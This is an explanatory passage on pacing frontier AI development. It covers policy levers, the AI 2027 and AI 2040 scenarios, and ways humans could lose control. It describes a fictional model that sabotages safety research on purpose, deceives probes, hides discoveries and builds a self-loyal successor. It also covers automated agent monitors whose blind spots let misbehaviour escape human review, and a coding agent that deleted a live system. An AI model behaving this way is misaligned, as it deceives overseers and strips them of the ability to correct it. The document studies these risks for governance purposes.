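| Licensing | Slow to enact, then weeks for each model | Usually release | Officials can revoke a licence, but not recall published weights |
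| Capability thresholds | Fast once reliable tests exist | Training, internal use or release | Moderate; each change reopens the argument about where to set them |
| Limits on AI in AI research | Fast, if a regulator has authority and inspectors | Internal development | Easy to relax |
| Liability | Existing law applies now, but cases take years | Any conduct that causes provable harm | Slow; courts follow precedent |

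Export controls on chips work best before the chips leave the country. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had yet shipped. The department did not issue an interim rule on another gap, which had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, until 16 November. Members of both parties now want to add tighter controls to the annual defence bill. This is often quicker than passing a separate law, because Congress passes the defence bill every year.

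For slowing American developers, the most detailed menu comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*. They suggest starting with the simplest option and moving to better but harder ones:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies would use all their computing power to serve customers, and none to improve models.
2. **Quotas for computing power.** Companies might have to spend at least 70% on customers and 25% on safety research.
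3. **An age limit on research models.** Companies could use a model in AI research only once it had been finished for perhaps nine months. Lifland and colleagues recommend this as an alternative to quotas, not an addition.
4. **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would cap it.

The example quotas leave 5% of computing power for everything else, including new frontier models. Gan's model assumed that racing labs spend 50% on capability research, so the quotas would cut that share about tenfold. Most obviously, companies could cheat by labeling capability research as "safety". Lifland and colleagues would have companies publish almost all the code and results from the safety quota, which removes much of the reward for cheating because rivals could copy the work. Becker's California bill has the same problem and could include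 the same publication requirement.

Nine months is also three to four and a half times as long as the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed waiting period.

A limit on risk would be the most flexible, since a company could speed up whenever it found a safer method. But its effect would depend heavily on the number chosen. Lifland and colleagues give the example of less than 1% existential risk a month. If the whole industry ran at that limit, the risk would add up to about 11% over a year and 45% over five years. Assessors also have no tested way to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

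Lifland and colleagues claim that the US government could require pacing today with little setup. That is plausible in practice, because auditors can check how a company divides its computing power more easily than they can judge whether a model is dangerous. The legal basis is much less certain, because a court could block an order that stretched an old statute too far, as the Supreme Court did with the vaccination rule for employers.

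Amodei combines several of these levers, including embedded evaluators and the waiting period. According to Common Dreams, he also proposes that companies assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, that the government be able to block a model that independent testers find unsafe, and that companies meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The risk assessments and thresholds would affect development earlier than a licence for release can. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, replies that nothing in the package would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

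### Deciding in advance

A legislature can shorten later delays by passing one law that names the harm to prevent and letting an agency fill in and update the details. The EU's strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can change that number unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. By contrast, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets a threshold of 10^26 operations that could change only if Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That would protect companies from arbitrary changes by an official, but it would also leave an outdated threshold in force whenever Congress is deadlocked.

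Setting a trigger in advance, as Anthropic's safety policy partly does, saves more time. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest defining the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers pass it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Suppose agreeing on a response takes ten months and carrying it out takes two. Agreeing on the response beforehand would cut the delay after the warning from twelve months to two.

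The law also has to specify what happens if the government misses its deadline. The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, and the review could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk reports that the developer could release the model if the agency had not finished by then. Under the MONITOR Act, which requires approval, an unfinished review would presumably keep the model off the market. An understaffed agency would therefore expose the public to risk under the first bill and delay developers under the second.

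All these methods concentrate power in a few officials, who may use it badly. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before the export order. Commerce gave a security reason for the order, but neither side explained what changes had resolved the problem, so outsiders could not easily rule out other motives. Sam Altman objected to the government "picking the customers" for new models. Lifland and colleagues warn that their preferred option, the limit on risk, is especially vulnerable to malice or incompetence because assessing risk is subjective.

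Published reasons, orders that expire and quick review by a judge would reduce the danger of abuse without much delay. Courts can issue temporary orders within days. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that relies on judges but sets a very high threshold. The government could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Only the Commerce Department could ask a court to act.

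*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill would make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. The June order supports this argument, because a way around a model's safeguards might not have met the draft's threshold of imminent mass harm, and the draft forbids any other agency to suspend a model.

Executive orders are quick to issue but easy to cancel. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

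### The case against regulation

The Trump administration opposes slowing down mainly because it expects other countries to continue. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, as saying that "there is no magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries as well. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium for the same reason, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The strength of this objection depends on how far Chinese developers rely on American models. The objection applies fully to a long pause but hardly at all to incident reports.

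Opponents also argue that existing law is enough. Clayton has pointed to consumer-protection and product-liability law, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and Trump has said the government already has tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The export order partly supports Trump's claim, but that power is weakest over models used inside companies, where the attack on Hugging Face began and recursive self-improvement would take place. Liability also does too little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe, because the company can't pay for damage greater than everything it owns.

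A more technical objection is that lawmakers would be requiring tests that nobody knows how to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the risk evaluations and outside audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist. Companies could end up with certificates that mean little. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project share this worry about Amodei's plan, which they think could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They see this as a flaw in judging models case by case, so the objection has less force against limits that don't require judging each model, such as quotas for computing power.

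Regulation may also protect the companies that already lead. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. Lawmakers can mostly solve this by exempting small companies, as the Kill Switch Act's revenue test does, though the test is flawed. It is harder to stop large companies from shaping the rules.

Anthropic's draft is the clearest example. It would have overridden certain state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI at first called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Six weeks later he wrote that Anthropic's lobbying was consistent with a company that wanted as little democratic oversight as possible. As a fair test, he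 proposed writing a strong bill based on Amodei's essay and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

Advocacy groups drew a different conclusion from the same distrust. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and no weakening of strong state laws (ARI, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act would not meet the first of these demands.

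Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the harm that a badly designed policy could do. They still favour preparation, partly because an unprepared government may respond to public anger with something cruder, such as a broad ban on new data centres. This could well happen, given that 64% of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast. People who fear clumsy regulation therefore also have reason to want careful rules early.

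### Beyond one country

A national law leaves foreign developers free to continue. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build ways to pace automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

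Lifland and colleagues' claim that the United States could begin pacing AI development today concerns only American companies, so it doesn't contradict this. The US government can send auditors into those companies and take them to court if they refuse. Nobody has that authority over both American and Chinese developers, so each country would need to verify what the other was doing.

Verification starts with finding the chips. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to confirm where its chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the network they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check that the snapshots matched. Reinforcement learning complicates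 this, because a model spends much of its training generating text, just as it does when serving customers. Inspectors would also need to avoid learning commercial or military secrets. Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up research on such methods before they need them.

Talks between the United States and China have produced a way to communicate but no limits on AI. After the two presidents met in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed to a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. When Amodei praised the talks on 30 November, he named the incident hotline as the concrete result. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January, also favours a crisis channel with China, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier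 AI*.

A hotline can lead to a larger agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, and less than two months later they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. If AI follows the same pattern, the first limit that the United States and China accept will probably cover something visible from outside, such as the size of new data centres, rather than the use of AI in AI research, which takes place inside the companies.

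## What do scenario analyses show about the chances to change course?

No two governments have yet agreed to limit AI development, so nobody can observe how well such a limit would work or when it would come too late. Scenario analysis is a partial substitute for that evidence. Analysts describe several possible futures in detail and look for the decisions that would lead to one rather than another.

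The method grew out of a similar lack of experience. In the 1950s Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote scenarios of nuclear war because no general had fought a war between two nuclear powers. Planners at Shell, led by Pierre Wack, later adapted the method for business. In the early 1970s they described a future in which oil-producing countries held back supply and prices jumped, as happened in October 1973. Shell is reputed to have responded faster than its rivals, though much of the evidence comes from its own planners.

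Analysts usually start with driving forces, such as how fast AI capabilities improve. These are the uncertain factors that shape most of the others. The analysts then work through events step by step and check them for consistency. For instance, a scenario in which governments control every advanced chip can't also have hobbyists training frontier models unless the analysts explain where the hobbyists got the computing power. At a branching point, where a decision could plausibly go either way, the analysts follow both branches to see what the decision changes.

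*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, describes five scenarios with two endings each. It arranges them roughly by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated frontier development is. Slow progress gives regulators more time, while concentration leaves them fewer companies to regulate but makes each one more powerful. In the "Plateau" scenario, AI hits technical limits and stays useful but narrow, so there is much less need to act quickly.

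Governments use the method too. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, ranging from one in which AI disappoints to one in which people widely use systems that seem as generally capable as humans. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) describes a workshop that draws partly on OECD scenarios. Participants from unions, industry and civil society start from a slow and a fast scenario for 2030, then work backwards to identify what would have to begin in 2026. Measures that would help in both scenarios are worth taking even without knowing which one will happen. The exercise is less helpful for deciding whether to slow AI down, because doing so may be vital in the fast scenario and wasteful in the slow one.

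A scenario can show that a decision would matter if events ran a certain way, but not how likely those events are. Suppose a pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 20% in the circumstances a scenario describes. If those circumstances have a 10% chance of arising, a figure that must come from outside the scenario, being ready to pause lowers the overall risk by 4 percentage points, plus or minus any effect of pausing in other futures.

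### A vote in October 2027

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its models to help build the next. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its newest model, Agent-4, and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

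OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Adding random noise to the model improves its results on some safety research, which would make sense if Agent-4 had been doing that research badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts of deception, although such probes raise false alarms. After someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to decide whether the company may keep using Agent-4.

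The safety researchers tell the committee that the project now depends on a model nobody can trust. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

Inconclusive evidence can still be strong enough to act on. If a committee member put the chance of misalignment at 30% before seeing the warning signs, and those signs were three times as likely from a misaligned model as from a sound one, the member should raise that estimate to 56%. The member still has to decide how much risk to accept for a two-month lead.

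In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they can communicate only in English, which people and weaker models can read. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of the model saved at different times, get contradictory answers and conclude that it has been hiding discoveries. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent replacement. Even in this ending, called "slowdown", the replacement speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

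In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the same committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and humanity eventually dies out.

If two committee members changed their minds, the result would reverse. But the vote to slow down helps only because the investigation after it succeeds, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought it very plausible that nobody would catch a model scheming like this. An easier chance to change course had also passed by the time of the vote in October, when there was hardly time to negotiate an arms control treaty for AI. American officials had considered one in August but preferred to extend their lead, and Chinese approaches led to nothing.

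Slowing down also creates a new danger. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president effectively closes the most advanced projects of five American rivals and has them sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%. A small group of executives and officials now controls the most powerful AI, and a few of them fantasise about taking over the world.

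AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes one of the premises by placing two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain, which is closer to how the industry looked at the start of 2026. In the original slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends October training a weaker model. With rivals that close, a month of such work would use up its whole lead, so a committee with power over only one company would find it harder to vote for a slowdown.

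### When such a decision might come

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the vote comes 30 months after publication. If the whole scenario unfolded at 65% of its predicted pace, the vote would come after 46 months, in about February 2029.

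A newer estimate gives nearly the same date. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put his median for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the scenario, the vote comes within weeks of AI reaching about that level. Because both dates come from the same group, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. *AI 2027* also used the year the group considered most likely, and the group's median forecasts were somewhat later.

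If the dates are roughly right, the decision could fall around the time a new American president takes office in January 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, estimates that the technology for inspecting other countries' data centres would take one to two years to get ready. For the new president to have it in February 2029, work would need to begin between early 2027 and early 2028.

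### A deal before the crisis

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action called Plan A and describes year by year what would happen if governments followed it. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal.

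Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* set out the main steps:

1. Both governments declare where their chips are, pause the training of new models and let chip factories supply only licensed customers.
2. They move nearly all existing chips into data centres that each side can inspect.
3. Training resumes, but companies must publish their research methods. They keep the models' weights private, so that a secret project or a terrorist cannot use them.
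4. In the early 2030s the two countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities, always at the same time.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and set vast numbers of copies to work on alignment.
6. Once they are confident that AI is fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give it the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

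The two scenarios place the power to steer in different hands.

| | *AI 2027*, slowdown | *AI 2027*, race | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A committee of company and government members, later the president | The same committee | The American and Chinese governments |
| Main levers | Isolating and replacing the model; taking over rivals' computing power | Retraining and extra monitoring | Control of chips, inspections and a shared ceiling |
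| Who can check | Outside researchers invited by the company | Mostly the company's own staff and models | Inspectors from both countries; anyone can read the research |

Plan A assumes, among other things, that China will agree to it, because a country that expects to lose the race should welcome an enforced tie. This is plausible while the American lead is large, but less so if the lead is only two or three months, as Asia Society estimates, since China might then hope to win.

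Inspectors also have to find the chips. The AI Futures Project thinks they could locate about 98.5%, because most are in data centres too big to hide and many of the others can be traced through sales records. If the declared stock doubled every year and the hidden stock stayed the same, the hidden share would fall from 1.5% to about 0.05% in five years. Better algorithms would let the hidden chips do more, so Plan A is designed to get most of its progress from larger training runs, which inspectors can see. The group calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

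The deal then has to last. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades but the 2015 agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The group prefers Plan A to a complete halt, which it calls Plan S, mainly because it expects any treaty to end eventually and wants to have used the time to solve alignment. Someone who trusts treaties more, or thinks expert-level AI would be too dangerous to use for research, should prefer the halt.

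A deal that breaks down could leave the world worse off than before, because chips would have kept accumulating. If computing power doubled every year, the world would have ten times as much after a little over three years, and a renewed race would go faster. To prevent this, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its data centres to keep its rival from seizing them, and the race would resume from roughly where it had stopped.

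That arrangement is ingenious but fragile, since it requires two governments to put their most valuable machines within reach of a rival. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project concludes that building so many data centres is a good idea only if covert projects are a serious concern and both the inspections and the destruction are reliable. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that even without a treaty, a pause that fails to reduce the danger can use up political support and a country's lead, but it still considers a simple slowdown probably better than none.

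The group puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if they do. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 4 to 17% chance that the world both follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. He still recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

These odds are low partly because Plan A assumes that the United States acts wisely. When Kokotajlo explained this on a Lawfare podcast, Kevin Frazier joked that it would be nice if all policy ideas could simply come true. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would probably take over the AI companies instead of leaving them in private hands. *AI 2027* does show the president taking some of that control. Another reader, in *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, suspected that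 much of the Plan A scenario was too strange to persuade policymakers. Yet US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to 80,000 Hours.

In August, Lifland and colleagues changed the order of the steps, writing that it may be better to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad later. Slowing American companies would also slow the Chinese companies that learn from them, so domestic rules need not wait for a treaty.

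### Can careful innovation survive a race?

Scenarios can also test existing approaches to governing technology. *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from ASU's Future of Being Human initiative, uses *AI 2027* in this way. Under responsible innovation, as Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten defined it in 2013, innovators should think ahead about consequences, involve the people affected, question their own aims and change course in response to what they learn.

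In the test, these methods proved inadequate for a world like that of *AI 2027*. Public consultation takes months, and the scenario has major advances every month. Consultation also requires openness, but companies keep their best models secret. A company that stops to reflect also loses ground to its rivals. Other proposed tools include licences for large training runs, an international inspectorate and systems that automatically shut down a model that exceeds set limits.

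An OpenAI research tool wrote the report, and Andrew Maynard, who directs the initiative, reviewed and edited it. The title page discloses this and warns of possible mistakes. The report is best read as an organised argument rather than new evidence. It also assumes AI will progress as fast as the scenario describes, so it contains little about responsible innovation if progress is slower.

The scenario suggests that public involvement can matter even in a race. In the slowdown ending, the committee acts partly because of immense public pressure, which began with the leak. This pressure is a crude form of inclusion, and it comes very late. Plan A would give the older methods a better chance by removing all three obstacles. It would slow research, publish it and end the race.

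### Simulating the response

A scenario written as a story follows one path at a time. System dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s, uses equations, so an analyst can change one number and rerun the whole scenario. The equations track stocks, such as the amount of regulation in force, and the flows that raise or lower them.

For AI, such a model can have three layers: development, what people perceive of it, and how they respond. Capabilities speed up their own growth and sometimes cause harm. People notice some of the harm and demand regulation, which slows development, but lobbying weakens that demand. AI also helps with safety research, though safety and capabilities research compete for the same staff and computing power.

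A small version shows what decides the outcome. Let C be capability and L the limit that regulation imposes, in the same units. Suppose that the excess of C over L drives both further growth and further regulation:

dC/dt = a·(C − L)
dL/dt = k·(C − L)

Here a is the growth rate without regulation and k is the strength of the response. As in the earlier control model, the excess shrinks only if k is larger than a, so the long-run result depends on the ratio k/a. In the table, C starts at 1 and L at 0, and capability would double every four months without regulation.

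| k/a | Capability after two years | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | Exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 15 | Exponential growth at half the rate |
| 0.9 | 6.2 | Exponential growth at a tenth of the rate |
| 1 | 5.2 | Steady growth |
| 1.1 | 4.4 | Levels off at 11 |
| 2 | 2.0 | Levels off at 2 |

Growth looks much the same for the first two years whether the ratio is 0.9 or 1.1, so an official might not know whether it would ever level off.

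Delay also matters here. A ratio of 2 works if regulators see the excess three months late, but the system never settles if they see it six months late.

The response also weakens at every step between a harm and an enforced rule. Suppose the response ratio would be 3 if nothing were lost, but each of five steps passes on only 80% of the pressure. The ratio falls to 0.98, which is just too weak. A law requiring companies to report incidents might raise the first step to 95%, which would lift the ratio to 1.17 and change the long-run result. This is a good argument for modest transparency laws, but it depends on the chosen numbers. If each step passed on 75%, the same law would raise the ratio only from 0.71 to 0.90, and growth would still run away.

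Nobody has measured these percentages. Smooth equations also leave out single events, such as an accident that leads a legislature to pass a law within a week after refusing to for years. Such a model is more useful for finding where the response is lost than for predicting when regulation will catch up.

### Games with human players

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies, and facilitators decide what their choices lead to. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described what facilitators had observed in 43 games over four years. Races for AI tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements, but found it hard to keep them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

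The games suggest that people in competing roles will look for agreements, which makes a deal like Plan A's somewhat less far-fetched. But they are poor evidence of how often real leaders would succeed in reaching one. Players don't face voters or lose fortunes, and the designers decide in advance how dangerous AI is and what effect each action has. The findings also come from facilitators' experience, not from a controlled comparison of groups playing under different rules.

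*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises of its own and comments from more than 100 people. Because the exercises helped shape the story, they aren't independent evidence for it.

### Are the conclusions built in?

One objection to scenarios is that a writer can arrange events to produce a disaster or a rescue. The history of *AI 2027* gives this objection some support. Its race ending followed what the writers found most plausible, but according to a note in *AI 2027*, the slowdown ending was harder to write because they were aiming for a good outcome. The slowdown ending therefore shows that a rescue is conceivable from that starting point, but it provides very little evidence about how often one would succeed.

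Adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing while making it less likely. If a scenario needs ten things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all ten is about 11%. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The forecasters rated the break as more likely when the question also included a Soviet invasion of Poland, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone.

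Some critics reject the premises of both scenarios. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

Kokotajlo defends detailed scenarios as a form of what he calls "scenario scrutiny". Many ambitious plans sound reasonable until someone works out, month by month, who would do what and how others would react. Plan A's data centres in Canada and Mongolia, for example, address what would happen to the chips if a treaty failed, which a shorter proposal could have left out. Dated predictions also let other people check the work. A vaguer forecast would have avoided the embarrassment of the 65% figure.

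This is a good defence of using scenarios to find flaws in a plan, but a weaker defence of their conclusions, because the people who write the plan usually choose the obstacles too. The project behind *AI 2027* invited critics to write alternatives and planned to award prizes for the best ones. The alternatives are most useful if some of their writers doubt that AI will speed up its own development at all.

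## Could the ability to steer be lost, and how would anyone know?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people lose the ability to steer because a model deceives its makers. They could also lose it without deception, and might not notice until they tried to change something. AI research could move faster than people can check it. Governments and businesses could come to depend on systems they cannot switch off. Institutions could stop needing people, or a small group could gain control that nobody else can challenge. These dangers overlap, but each would leave different evidence.

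### Research that people no longer check

AI first speeds up the parts of research that are easiest to automate, such as writing code. People still check the results, so checking becomes the slowest step. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. Suppose writing and checking each take half of a project's time. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast, and checking now takes 91% of the time. Managers then have a strong reason to reduce checking or have AI do it. If they do, each model helps to build the next with less human scrutiny, until nobody understands the systems well enough to correct them.

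Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Automated systems do most of the monitoring of the company's AI agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. One monitor examines every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in all. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

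Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per thousand, so people see roughly one transcript in every one to two million. Those may well be the right ones to review, but any kind of misbehaviour the monitors can't recognise will probably never reach a human reviewer.

### Systems that nobody can withdraw

A hospital or ministry might start using AI for routine work. The AI proves reliable, the staff who used to do the work leave, and other departments connect their systems to it. Switching it off would now stop the service, so managers keep it running even after they learn of a fault, and regulators hesitate to order a shutdown.

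For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigations and AI safety and found signs of the early steps toward losing the ability to steer. As agents prove useful, their operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. The paper also describes a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services, in which a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt the live system, and the service was down for 13 hours.

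People can also lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the tool was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them may have contributed to the drop.

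The American export order of June 2026 showed that a government could get two frontier models taken offline, but this was an easy test because both had only just launched and few customers could have come to rely on them. Withdrawing a model that banks had used for two years would be much harder.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, soldiers, customers and taxpayers. In rich countries, roughly half of tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions, mostly on wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how AI could weaken this dependence without any sudden breakthrough or hostile AI system.

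Companies replace workers because AI is cheaper, and those that refuse lose business. Wages and the taxes on them shrink, so governments rely more on revenue from AI companies. Officials also use AI for administration and policing. Strikes then put no pressure on employers or the state, and a government that ignores its citizens has less to lose. People may still vote, but the institutions that protect the vote no longer depend on their work or taxes.

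*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the economic part of this chain to its end, when people cannot afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from how societies adopt AI and support people, because no single model causes the harm.

Each step is plausible, but the chain depends on AI becoming good enough to replace nearly everyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, noting that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled while a third of all work still needed people, those workers could have more bargaining power than before, because all other work would depend on theirs. Voters could also get governments to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, provided they did so while governments still had to listen to them.

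### Control that nobody else can challenge

A company or government with a slight lead could use its AI to speed up its own research and pull further ahead. It could then use AI in place of the engineers, officials or soldiers who might have refused an order. By then, rivals, courts and voters might be unable to stop it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power. A seven-week lead, which is typical for the top model on Epoch AI's index, means about 32% more capability if capability doubles every four months. If capability doubled every month, the same lead would mean three times the capability.

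According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks companies of 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, which would leave far fewer people who could object or warn the public. For now, the short leads among released models suggest that no company is too far ahead for others to catch up, though one could be further ahead with models it has not released.

### How strong is the loop?

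Most of the evidence so far concerns AI research moving faster than people can check it, and much of it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

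The index doesn't follow a standard method, and Business Today notes the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. The share of the work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how fast research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In November, METR estimated that the pace had nearly doubled, to 1.9 times its earlier rate. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, The Indian Express reports. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over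 the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding because its view of the obstacles had changed several times.

Research can go twice as fast without the acceleration sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues set out a test for whether it does. In simplified form, the strength of the loop is

S = r · g · c

Here r is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, g is how much research effort grows when AI gains one point on Epoch's capability index, and c is how many points AI gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Acceleration sustains itself if S is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1 and c at about 6.5, so for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

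Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI's help to engineers was negligible or at least unproven. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the strength of the loop would be 0.6 at most.

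In the same model, a loop with a strength S below 1 still multiplies the effect of outside inputs such as staff and chips. If growth is steady, the multiplier is 1/(1 − S), which is 2.5 when S is 0.6, 5 when S is 0.8, and 10 when S is 0.9. Developers would therefore see progress speed up a great deal before the loop could sustain itself.

Crossing the threshold would also weaken an important way to steer AI development, because halting the growth of chip supply would no longer be enough to slow progress. Below the threshold, progress slows if staff and computing power stop growing, but above it, progress keeps accelerating with the staff and chips that companies already have.

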